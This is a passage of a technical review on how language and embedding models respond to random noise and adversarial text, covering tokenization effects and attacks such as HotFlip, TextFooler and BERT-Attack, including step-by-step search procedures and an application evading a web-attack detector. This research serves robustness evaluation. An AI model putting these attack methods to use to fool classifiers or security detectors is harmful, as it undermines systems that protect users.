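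The exponential fits character noise only roughly. At a rate of 10%, the fitted values of k imply that the models keep 42% to 57% of their score, but the measured range is 51% to 63%. Comparisons between models should therefore use the measured scores as well as k.

Tao and colleagues measure the spread between models with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, averaged over the noise rates. For embedding models it was 2.2% under word removal and 14.2% under character noise. Character noise lowers scores much more, and dividing by a smaller mean could exaggerate this contrast, but the contrast persists at similar levels of damage. With 30% of the words removed, the nine models kept between 63% and 65% of their score, a range of two points, compared with a range of twelve points when 10% of the characters were replaced.

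For language models, Tao and colleagues measured how far the noise shifts the probabilities of the next token. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The measure is 0 if the two sets of probabilities agree and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have no possible token in common. It requires the full list of probabilities, which restricted the test to open models, because companies that sell access to their models generally reveal only the chosen tokens or a few of the probabilities.

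The spread between language models was 2.0% under word removal and 4.8% under character noise. These percentages depend on the scale, because Tao and colleagues calculated them for 1 − JS, which can't fall below 0.31, and this limits how far apart the models' values can be. When they instead divided each model's JS by the level at which it stops rising, the spreads were 5.7% and 7.0%. Character noise still separates the models more, but by a much smaller factor than among embedding models. Differences between models explain only 0.7% of the variation in response to word removal and 4.6% in response to character noise. Nearly all the rest comes from the sentence and from where the noise falls.

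Larger models were not more robust by this measure. At a character rate of 10%, the average JS was lowest for Llama-2-7B, at 0.241, and highest for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, at 0.363. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, it rose from 0.306 at 3 billion parameters to 0.362 at 72 billion. But a larger JS doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one next token will show a large JS whenever that token changes, even if the new one is just as good.

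The common curve for word removal seems to come from training. Tao and colleagues measured eight encoders of different designs (models that turn text into vectors) before and after the same contrastive training, which rewards a model for giving related sentences similar vectors and unrelated sentences different ones. Before training, k for word removal ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. Afterwards, it was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all eight, the same range as for the nine finished models. The spread under character noise also shrank, from 29.7% to 13.0%, but stayed far above the 2.8% that remained for words. Something other than the training objective must make the models differ when characters change.

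### What one altered character does to the tokens

Tao and colleagues attribute the remaining spread to re-tokenization. A small example vocabulary from *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process. It contains all single letters and the strings "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". A tokenizer with this vocabulary encodes "revolution" as one token. Removing the word from a text removes that token and leaves its neighbours unchanged, so the token-edit distance is 1.

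Suppose someone types "revxlution" instead of "revolution". The vocabulary has no entry for the misspelling, and the shortest way to divide it is "re", "v", "x", "l" and "ution". The model receives these five tokens in place of the usual one, and none of them matches it, so the token-edit distance is 5. A tokenizer with a different vocabulary would split the typo differently, so the same typo damages the two models' inputs in different ways, while a missing word affects both in much the same way.

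Three of the paper's experiments support this account, some more strongly than others. The spread under character noise was 14.2% across all nine embedding models, but only 8.6% and 5.6% within two groups whose models share a tokenizer. Models that share a tokenizer also tend to share an architecture, so the tokenizer may not fully explain the smaller spread.

In another experiment, Tao and colleagues held the number of altered characters constant and grouped them into blocks. As the block length increased from 1 to 12 characters, the token-edit distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36 per original token, and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. But longer blocks also leave more words untouched, so the number of damaged words changes along with the amount of re-tokenization.

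The most direct test used CANINE, a model that reads single characters, so a typo can't break up its tokens. Tao and colleagues gave it the same contrastive training as three models that read word pieces. At a character rate of 10%, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the others kept between 49% and 55%. When words were removed instead, all four kept 85% to 90%. This is good evidence that reading word pieces makes typos more harmful, though it rests on a single character-level model that also differs from the others in its design.

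### Separating re-tokenization from the number of edits

Token-edit distance differs four- to tenfold between character noise and word removal. Tao and colleagues attribute this gap to re-tokenization, but it has more than one source. Their measurements for five tokenizers at a rate of 10% are below, with each distance divided by the length of the original token sequence.

| Tokenizer | Word removal | Character noise | Ratio |
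|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

The values for word removal are close to 0.10 because removing a tenth of the words removes about a tenth of the tokens. The values for character noise depend on both the number of edits and the effect of each edit. English text has around five times as many characters as words, so at equal rates character noise alters about five characters for every word that word removal deletes.

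The paper also reports that altering one character changes between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, while removing one word changes between 1.0 and 1.7. At the midpoints of these ranges, a character edit causes about 2.4 times as much token-edit distance as a word removal. The average ratio in the table is 7.4, so re-tokenization accounts for a factor of about 2.4 and the larger number of character edits accounts for the remaining factor of about three. That remaining factor is below five partly because several errors often fall in the same word, which can only be split once.

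Such overlaps probably also explain why the ratio falls towards four at higher rates. At a character rate of 50%, 97% of five-letter words contain an error, so further errors add little to the distance, whereas the distance from word removal keeps growing in proportion to the rate. The factor of three is also specific to English. It would differ in a language with longer words, and it has no clear value for one written without spaces.

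Even in these experiments, token-edit distance predicts harm imperfectly. Tao and colleagues found that at equal token-edit distance, a word edit moves the model's representation of the text about three times as far as a character edit. They conclude that the number of changed tokens explains much of the effect of noise, but not all of it. This is plausible because removing a content word takes away information that the fragments of a misspelt word may still carry.

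A character edit causes 2.4 times the token-edit distance of a word removal, but each unit of that distance has a third of the effect on the representation. A single character edit should therefore move these models' representations roughly 0.8 times as far as removing a word.

If 10% of characters change, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error. The curve for word removal, with k = 1.5, predicts that a model would keep e^(−1.5 × 0.41), or 54%, of its STS-B score if all those words were missing. The nine embedding models kept between 51% and 63%, and the three models that Tao and colleagues trained alongside CANINE kept between 49% and 55%. CANINE kept 70%, well above the prediction, so it apparently recovers part of the content of misspelt words. A human reader would usually recover far more, since most words with one wrong letter remain easy to recognise.

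Testers can avoid some of this confusion by setting the noise budget in tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) defines its corruption rate as a share of the tokens in the clean text. For a passage of 200 tokens and a rate of 30%, its procedure deletes, replaces or misspells words until those words account for about 60 of the original tokens, and it records the rate achieved. Typos and deletions at the same rate therefore affect about the same amount of the original text. However, a misspelt word can split into more tokens than it had before, so the token-edit distance may exceed the budget.

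*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026), which studies training rather than robustness, describes a stricter control. One of its two kinds of noise replaces tokens with plausible but wrong ones, chosen from the candidates that a small language model ranks between 10th and 50th. Each replacement must begin with a space and encode as a single token, so that it takes up exactly the place of the original. If no candidate qualifies, the original token stays. At a requested rate of 10%, the actual rate was 9.77% for these replacements and 9.99% for uniformly random ones. Such filters reduce the amount of noise only slightly, and they rule out re-tokenization as a cause of the result.

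### The same text in different tokens

The opposite design isolates re-tokenization by leaving every character of the text unchanged. A typical tokenizer's vocabulary contains the short pieces it merged into longer ones, so a text can be divided in many ways besides the standard one. A tester with direct access to the model can feed it "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" instead of "revolution". The token-edit distance is 4, but the character distance is 0, so the meaning is certain to be the same.

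*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* reports such experiments with OLMo-2 7B, an open model. The procedure selects each standard token with a fixed probability. It replaces each selected token with a sequence of shorter vocabulary entries, chosen uniformly from all the sequences that spell the same text.

One experiment tested whether the model recognises a text that has been divided into tokens at random. The prompt contained a Wikipedia passage divided this way, followed by the same passage in standard tokens, and included a statement that the two were identical. Adding the randomly divided copy lowered the model's NLL on the standard passage from about 2.5 nats per token to about 0.06, which corresponds to a typical probability of 94% per token. The model could hardly have predicted the passage so well without matching the fragments to the normal words. Early in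 training, the randomly divided copy barely helped. The ability developed as training went on, although training used only the standard division.

Recognising the text did not prevent changes in the output. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that automatic tests mark as solved or unsolved, OLMo-2 failed more often with randomly divided prompts, and the failure rate rose with the share of divided tokens. The outcome could also depend on how the same text was divided. The experimenters tried 256 random divisions for each of five problems, and 20 of the 1,280 prompts led to a correct program, with at least one success for each problem.

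The size of the effect varies between models. Qwen3-8B lost very little on HumanEval, while models from the Gemma and Pythia families lost considerably more.

The study also compared random divisions with typos, and the typos did less harm on HumanEval. This is surprising because only the typos alter the text. The study suggests that visible changes help the model find more varied solutions, some of which work. Token distance is a simpler explanation. The randomly divided prompts contained more tokens than those with typos, which indicates that they were further from the usual token sequence. The typos also appeared only in the task description, not in the surrounding code.

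Steger and colleagues trained a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters on questions about letters, such as which of four words contains the most b's or which one ends in "o". With standard tokenization, it answered 94.0% correctly. When they chose each question's tokenization uniformly at random from all possible ones, accuracy fell to 64.2%.

The drop is large partly because the task depends on how tokens relate to letters. Yet finer divisions should make such questions easier, since they expose the letters that a long token hides. Another result from the same paper suggests that they can: after training on random divisions, the model scored 92.8% with standard tokens and about 6 points more with random ones. The original drop therefore came from the model's lack of practice with such input, since the input still contained everything needed for the answer.

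The effect was much smaller on more general questions. Steger and colleagues gave a Llama model of about 8 billion parameters ten worked examples and then a question in random tokens, with an average of three splits for every original token. Accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 5.2 percentage points on six sets of questions about science, everyday knowledge and social situations. On PIQA, which tests knowledge of the physical world, it fell from 81.4% to 80.2%. The same model lost 11.5 points on the letter questions.

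Each split adds at least one token, so the randomly split questions, with three splits per token, had a token-edit distance of at least three per original token. Character noise at 10% causes a distance of 0.66 to 0.86 per token. A tester who used only token-edit distance would therefore judge the split questions to be about four times as heavily altered as text with one wrong character in ten, even though the splits changed no characters.

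The small losses also suggest that re-tokenization alone does not explain the damage from typos. If breaking words into unfamiliar pieces were enough to destroy their content, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model should have failed on most questions. A typo also makes the pieces spell the wrong word, and the two changes together may cause the damage. The experiments do not settle this, because the embedding models that Tao and colleagues tested are much smaller than the Llama model and were scored on a different task.

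### Lost information or a failing model

When the text itself changes, accuracy can fall because the model fails to use information that is still there or because the information is gone. None of the four studies asked people whether the noisy texts still meant the same thing. Chan and colleagues also had no correct answers to compare the model's output with, since an encyclopedia passage has many acceptable continuations.

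Tao and colleagues did measure accuracy in one experiment, and the effect of noise depended heavily on the task. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on clean examples and then tested it with character noise. Accuracy at sorting news by topic stayed at 67% at a noise rate of 10% and fell to 46% at 30%. Accuracy on SST-2, the film review sentences, fell from 90% to 79% at 10% and to 57% at 30%, where guessing would give about 50%. The masking certificates showed the same contrast between news topics and short reviews.

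At a character rate of 30%, 83% of five-letter words contain an error, so some of these reviews must be unreadable. Much of the information survives, however, as results from a second model in the same experiment show. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55% on the reviews at this rate when trained on clean text, and 74% when its training included noisy examples. Both versions scored 91% on clean reviews. The noisy reviews must therefore have contained enough information to classify at least 74% of them correctly, and the version trained on clean text failed to use a good part of it. The highest achievable accuracy could be above 74%, and finding it would require people to read the noisy reviews and record which verdicts they can still identify.

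## Searches for the most damaging flips

A search looks for the flips that harm the output most, so it measures the worst case, while random flips measure the average case. Let S(x) be the set of altered texts that the tester allows for an original text x with correct answer y. The average-case error is the share of texts x′ in S(x) for which the model's answer f(x′) ≠ y. The worst-case error is 1 if S(x) contains any such text and 0 otherwise. Both definitions assume that y is still the correct answer for every text in S(x).

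Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that if each of W words has T possible substitutes, S(x) contains (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. Practical searches try only a small part of such a set and can miss a text that makes the model fail, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no such text exists.

Researchers call such a search an attack. *TextAttack* (2020), which presents a software library for them, divides each attack into four parts. The goal defines success, such as making the model predict any wrong label. The transformation generates possible changes, the constraints rule out unsuitable ones, and the search method selects which of the remaining changes to try.

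### HotFlip and the gradient estimate

The simplest search tries every possible flip and measures the loss J, a number that rises as the model gives the correct answer less probability. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, finding one flip this way takes 200 × 69 = 13,800 runs of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) estimated the effect of all these flips from a single run and one computation of the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes with each number in the input.

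HotFlip represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token actually present is 1 and all others are 0. Replacing token a with token b at position i lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_i^(b) − ∂J/∂x_i^(a)

where x_i^(b) is the entry for token b at position i. If the two derivatives are 0.9 and 0.2, for example, the flip should raise the loss by about 0.7. The search calculates this difference for every position and replacement and picks the largest.

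For a model that looks up embeddings, the same estimate equals (e_b − e_a) · g_i, where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two tokens and g_i is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i. Multiplying the embedding table by g_i once scores the whole vocabulary, so the method takes little compute even with 50,000 tokens.

The estimate is first-order, a straight-line extrapolation from the slope at the original text. The slope can change between the original token and its replacement, so the flip with the highest estimate may not do the most damage. To combine several flips, Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed the gradient after each one and used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions (here ten) at each stage.

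The main target was an AG News classifier that read single characters, so each token was a character. The search could change up to 10% of the characters, but no change could produce a known word. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. Random character changes succeeded much less often. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

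Training on random changes reduced the search's success rate only from 98.2% to 95.6%, while training on HotFlip's flips reduced it to 69.3%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also flipped whole words, using a classifier of film review sentences. A replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original and an embedding similarity above 0.8, and the search did not replace very common words. With these constraints, it found only 41 sentences that the classifier got wrong after one or two flips, or 2% of those it had originally got right. One of these flips changed "good" to "terrific" in a negative review.

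### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler. Unlike HotFlip, which needs the model's gradients, TextFooler needs only the probabilities that a classifier gives to each label.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. Rank the words by this fall.
2. Take the most important word and collect possible substitutes.
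3. Discard the substitutes that fail the filters, and run the classifier on the rest.
4. If any substitute changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability most, and go on to the next word.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses much the same method but gets its substitutes from BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in hidden words. In the main experiments, one copy of BERT generates the substitutes and another, trained as a classifier, is the target.

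| | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | fall in the correct label's probability when the word is deleted | fall in the correct label's score when a placeholder hides the word |
| Substitutes | up to 50 nearest words in an embedding space adjusted for synonyms | the words that BERT finds most probable at that position |
| Word filters | same part of speech, no very common words | no very common words, no listed antonyms in sentiment tasks |
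| Sentence filter | minimum similarity of sentence vectors, checked for each substitute | minimum similarity of sentence vectors, checked on the finished text |

TextFooler's list of candidates for a word is the same in every sentence, so a replacement can match the wrong sense of the word. In an example from Jin and colleagues, one man "shows" ransom money to another, and the attack replaced "shows" with "testify". BERT-Attack's candidates depend on the sentence and usually fit it better, but a word that fits isn't necessarily a synonym. For example, "dog" fits as well as "cat" in "I like the cat". Li and colleagues therefore leave the original word visible while BERT generates candidates, which steers it towards related words. They acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated to the original.

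Both attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of the classifiers of the time. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing an average of 6.1% of the words. BERT-Attack cut it to 11.4% by changing 4.4%, and it ran the classifier less than half as often.

Most of the attack's damage depended on the word ranking. Jin and colleagues tested this by choosing words at random while keeping the share of changed words and the choice of substitutes the same. BERT's accuracy on MR, a set of film review sentences, fell to only 68.3% with random words, compared with 11.5% with ranked words. On AG News, it fell to 80.8%, compared with 12.5%.

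Li and colleagues ran a similar test on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but let the number of changes vary. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% with the ranking and to 20.2% with a random order, which also raised the share of changed words from 8.8% to 12.2%. Even an attack that began with the least important words lowered accuracy to 27.2%. The ranking matters most when the attack can change only a few words, because a search with more changes available can make up for much of a poor order.

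Testers still use both attacks. *WADBERT* (2026) applied them, along with three others, to a detector of malicious web requests. The detector's accuracy after the attacks ranged from 63.2% to 83.9%, and the only gradient-based attack succeeded most often. The texts from BERT-Attack had sentence similarity scores above 0.92, but *WADBERT* cautions that such scores don't guarantee that a request is valid or that it still carries out the original attack on the website.

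### Why a model can fail the search and withstand random flips

In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured the worst and average cases for BERT on IMDB reviews. They took substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning, and filtered them by embedding similarity, allowing up to five per word.

To test the worst case, they searched for harmful substitutions in 1,000 reviews that BERT had classified correctly. They found such substitutions for 89.9% of the reviews, changing about 4.5 words on average in reviews that averaged 215 words.

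To measure the average case, they defined a region around each review, containing every text that can be made by replacing at most 25% of the review's words with substitutes. They drew 5,000 random texts from each region and calculated the share that BERT classified correctly. This share was above 0.9 for 90.66% of the regions. With 5,000 draws, the estimate for a region has at least a 99.5% probability of being within 0.025 of the true share.

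The two results are compatible because a search needs to find only one text that fools the classifier, even if such texts are rare. Suppose a region contains a million texts and 1,000 of them fool the classifier. A good search finds one of the 1,000, while a random draw has a 0.1% chance of doing so. If the two samples of reviews are comparable, at least 80% of the reviews must be both vulnerable to the search and stable under random substitution, because 89.9% and 90.66% together exceed 100% by about 80 points.

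The random texts probably differed from the originals far more than the texts found by the search did. The number of possible texts grows steeply with the number of substitutions, so most texts in a region are close to the 25% limit, which is more than 50 words for an average review. BERT therefore usually kept its answer after dozens of random substitutions but changed it after four or five chosen by the search. Random substitutions probably push the classifier in different directions and partly cancel out, while the search selects those that push it towards the wrong label.

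Yang and colleagues conclude that such models are usually robust to word substitution when no one is attacking them. This is reasonable for synonyms, but with a share of 0.9, one random text in ten can still fool the model. The result also does not cover typing errors.

When only a few words change, a search can check every altered text and find the exact worst case. Yang and colleagues found that BERT withstood every possible substitution of one word in 87.3% of a sample of reviews, of up to two words in 74.1%, and of up to three in 61.5%. Proving that a review was safe took an average of 3 seconds for one word and almost two hours for up to three.

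### Chosen and random flips at the same positions

The experiments with TextFooler and BERT-Attack varied which words were changed. Chan and colleagues instead kept the positions fixed and varied the replacements, using the same GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models as in their tests of random noise.

The search first drew a fixed share of token positions at random. At each position, it used the HotFlip gradient to shortlist the 50 tokens with the highest estimated loss. It tried them all and kept the one that raised the text's NLL most, or the original token if none raised it. For every flip the search made, a control text received a uniformly drawn token at the same position, so both texts have flips in the same places.

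| Model | NLL at 5%, chosen / random | NLL at 30%, chosen / random | Divergence at 5%, chosen / random | Divergence at 30%, chosen / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 / 4.81 | 11.03 / 8.52 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 / 4.54 | 9.87 / 8.41 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 / 4.38 | 10.68 / 8.35 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 / 4.29 | 10.34 / 8.29 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.58 |
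| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 / 4.22 | 10.09 / 8.87 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 / 3.92 | 9.80 / 8.61 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.57 |

The chosen flips did more damage in every comparison. Flip rate and Hamming distance are equal by design, so neither can explain the difference.

As the flip rate rises from 5% to 30%, the gap between searched and random flips grows from about 0.6 nats to between 1.2 and 2.5 in NLL, but shrinks from about 0.07 to about 0.05 in output divergence. NLL probably exaggerates the search's advantage, because it includes the flipped tokens and the search can raise it just by picking tokens that are very improbable in context. For the smallest GPT-2 model at 30%, an extra 8.4 nats per flipped token would account for the whole gap of 2.51. Output divergence is a more independent test because the search did not optimize for it. By that measure, the searched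 flips are clearly more damaging than random ones at 5%. At 30%, random flips already change most of the continuation, which leaves less room for a difference.

The gradient may account for only part of the damage. In the smallest GPT-2 model at 30%, a shortlist of one token gave an NLL of 8.91, only about 0.4 above the random control, while a shortlist of 100 gave 11.65. Most of the increase over the control therefore came from trying many tokens and keeping the most damaging one. A control that tried 50 random tokens at each position would show how much the gradient adds, but Chan and colleagues did not include one.

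The experiment probably also understates the worst case, because the positions were random. A full HotFlip search chooses the positions too, and the random-word control for TextFooler shows how much that choice can matter.

### What a success rate measures

An attack's success rate is the share of attacked texts on which it makes the model answer wrongly. The rate depends on the search and the filter as well as the model. The table below compares five success rates against BERT on MR, all for attacks that rank words by deletion, as TextFooler does. The first rate is calculated from the accuracy before and after the attack.

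| Source | Substitutes and filters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 50 embedding neighbours, sentence similarity | 87% |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 HowNet synonyms, at most 25% of words changed | 34% |
| Yoo and colleagues | HowNet, similarity of at least 0.9 | 54% |
| Yoo and colleagues | WordNet, similarity of at least 0.9 | 54% |
| Yoo and colleagues | embedding neighbours, word and sentence similarity of at least 0.9 | 17% |

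The three papers used separately trained BERT classifiers, which may explain some of the variation. But the last three rows are all for the same classifier, and the rate still ranges from 17% to 54% depending only on the choice of substitutes and filters.

The choice of search also matters, but less when the filter has removed most of the harmful texts. With HowNet substitutes, Yoo and colleagues found success rates from 48.8% for a search that took words in random order to 82.4% for particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of altered texts over many rounds. With the strictest set, the range was only 17.0% to 21.8%.

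A low success rate can therefore mean a robust model, a weak search or a strict filter. If the filter is too loose, a high rate can include texts whose correct answer has changed. Comparisons between models need the same search and filter, and even then the size of the difference depends on both. Yoo and colleagues tested two models on MR with the same beam search. Under the strictest filter, it fooled BERT on 21.8% of the texts and an LSTM, an older type of network, on 38.6%. With HowNet substitutes, the rates were 81.2% and 88.8%, so the gap fell from 17 points to 8.

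## How people and automatic checks judge whether meaning is preserved

A success rate measures robustness only if the altered texts are valid. Several studies asked people to judge texts produced by TextFooler, the word-substitution attack described above, and their results differ widely.

### The disagreement over TextFooler

Jin and colleagues, who designed the attack, had volunteers judge 100 altered film review sentences and 100 altered examples from SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Two native English speakers completed each task. They rated each altered text as similar to its original, ambiguous or dissimilar. Scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, these answers averaged 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. The judges also classified a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. Their labels for the original and altered versions of a text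 agreed in 92% of cases for the reviews and 85% for SNLI.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed paid online workers the original and altered passages side by side, with every differing character highlighted. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, close to "not sure".

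Hauser, Meng and colleagues later also asked about meaning in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), as did Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). The last column of the table shows all four results converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | What people judged | Average for TextFooler | Converted |
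|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | similarity of the two texts | 0.91 and 0.86 | 0.91 and 0.86 |
| Morris and colleagues | whether the highlighted changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | whether the altered text preserves the meaning | 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 4 | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | whether one highlighted change preserves the meaning | 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.41 |

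Morris and colleagues argue that asking raters whether two sentences are "similar" inflates the scores. Sentences that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things, so an attack that changes few words scores well. The crowdsourcing platform's ready-made form also asks about similarity, so a researcher who uses it unchanged will get scores that are too high.

How the texts are displayed also affects people's judgments, especially when the texts are long. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who compare two long documents don't look for the few words that differ. Highlighting those words makes people notice them, but it may also make them too strict by drawing attention to shades of meaning that an ordinary reader would overlook.

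It is unclear how much each factor contributes, because the studies also used different judges, datasets and target models. The target model probably does not explain the gap on film reviews. Jin and colleagues attacked an LSTM in their human study and Morris and colleagues attacked BERT, but Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed a similar share of words for both models (14.9% for the LSTM and 16.7% for BERT).

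People also disagree with each other. In the study by Morris and colleagues, ten judges chose among five answers for each text, and on average only about five judges chose the most common answer.

### Four constraints and stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues propose that a successful attack should satisfy up to four constraints, depending on its purpose. They illustrate the constraints with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

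- The meaning should stay the same, which rules out "a winter's day".
- The change should add no grammatical errors, which rules out "Shall I compares thee".
- The two texts should overlap, for example by having a small Levenshtein distance.
- A reader should not suspect an alteration, as one might on finding "gonna" in Shakespeare.

Someone trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but people who share an illegal copy of a document know that it has been altered and don't mind.

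TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an attack that evolves a population of altered texts, are both presented as preserving meaning and grammar and avoiding suspicion. GeneticAttack's texts averaged only 2.70 for meaning. LanguageTool, a free rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some are errors that people rarely make, such as putting a plural after "a" ("a grates, lanky flick"). Across 3,115 altered texts, the number of these rose from 20 to 294.

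Morris and colleagues tested whether altered sentences arouse suspicion. They mixed original review sentences with an equal number altered by TextFooler and asked judges which ones a computer had changed. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 57% of the altered sentences and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters, and named the result TFAdjusted. The filters use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For vectors u and v of length 1,

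‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so a minimum similarity is the same thing as a maximum distance. Morris and colleagues put TextFooler's minimum for word embeddings at 0.5, which allows a distance of 1 (Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7). To find a better value, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They settled on 0.90, which allows a distance of about 0.45.

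With that value fixed, they generated altered texts at five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per level. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. TFAdjusted uses these two thresholds and rejects any change that introduces an error detected by LanguageTool. The table compares the two attacks on BERT. Yelp contains business reviews, and the last two datasets had no human ratings.

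| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the fall. Removing it raises the success rate on IMDB to 87.1%, while removing only the sentence threshold raises it to 45.0% and removing only the grammar check raises it to 15.0%.

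In a random sample of ten attempts on film reviews, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once. In that one case, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "clever traits". Real failures remain under the strict filters. For example, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but classified it as positive when "film" was changed to "films".

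The thresholds make errors in both directions. Morris and colleagues fitted them to average ratings, and many individual texts can be rated below 4 even when the average is 4. Hauser and colleagues object that the thresholds also reject substitutions that people accept at lower similarities. The share of reviews for which a valid attack exists could therefore be higher or lower than a success rate of 13.9%.

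### From one substitution to a whole text

Hauser and colleagues asked people whether single-word substitutions preserved meaning. They collected 100 substitutions from each of four attacks on BERT, using news items and Yelp reviews, and showed each one highlighted in a fragment of about eleven words. Besides TextFooler and BERT-Attack, they tested PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, and BAE, which takes candidates from BERT. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved) for 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

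Most altered texts contain several substitutions. Let q be the probability that one substitution preserves the meaning, and p(i) the share of successful attacks that make exactly i substitutions. Hauser and colleagues call a text valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If the substitutions are independent, a text with i of them is valid with probability qⁱ, so overall

p(valid) = Σ p(i) qⁱ

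For TextFooler, q = 0.24. A text with one substitution is then valid with a probability of 24%, one with two 5.8%, and one with three 1.4%. Using the actual numbers of substitutions, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. (A total of 4% also implies that at most one successful TextFooler attack in six changed a single word, since these alone would otherwise contribute more than 4%.)

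Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutions in a text are not independent, but they expect this to make their estimates too high. People probably find it harder to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable alone.

Dependence can also raise the probability that a text is valid. Suppose half of the texts are easy to reword, with q = 0.48, and the other half are impossible to reword, with q = 0. The average q is still 0.24, but a text with two substitutions is valid with probability 0.48²/2, or 11.5%, which is twice what the formula gives. At the extreme, the substitutions in each text are either all valid or all invalid, and the probability is 24%. So if q is 0.24 among texts with several substitutions, at least 76% of those texts contain an invalid one, however strong the dependence.

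TextFooler's last substitution also tends to be milder than the others, because when any substitutes would change the label, it picks the most similar of them. In a text with only one substitution, that one is the last, so such texts should be valid more often than 24% of the time. The formula gives each of them about four times the weight of a text with two substitutions.

The definition of validity affects the result more than the independence assumption does. A text counts as invalid if any of its substitutions is invalid, so even if each substitution had a 90% chance of being valid, a text with ten would pass only 35% of the time. One inexact adjective makes a long review invalid, even if the review's verdict stays the same.

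The 4% figure may understate how many texts have a valid attack, because TextFooler stops at the first version that fools the classifier, even if that version is invalid. TFAdjusted rejects doubtful substitutions as it searches, so its success rates of 5% to 15% are a better guide.

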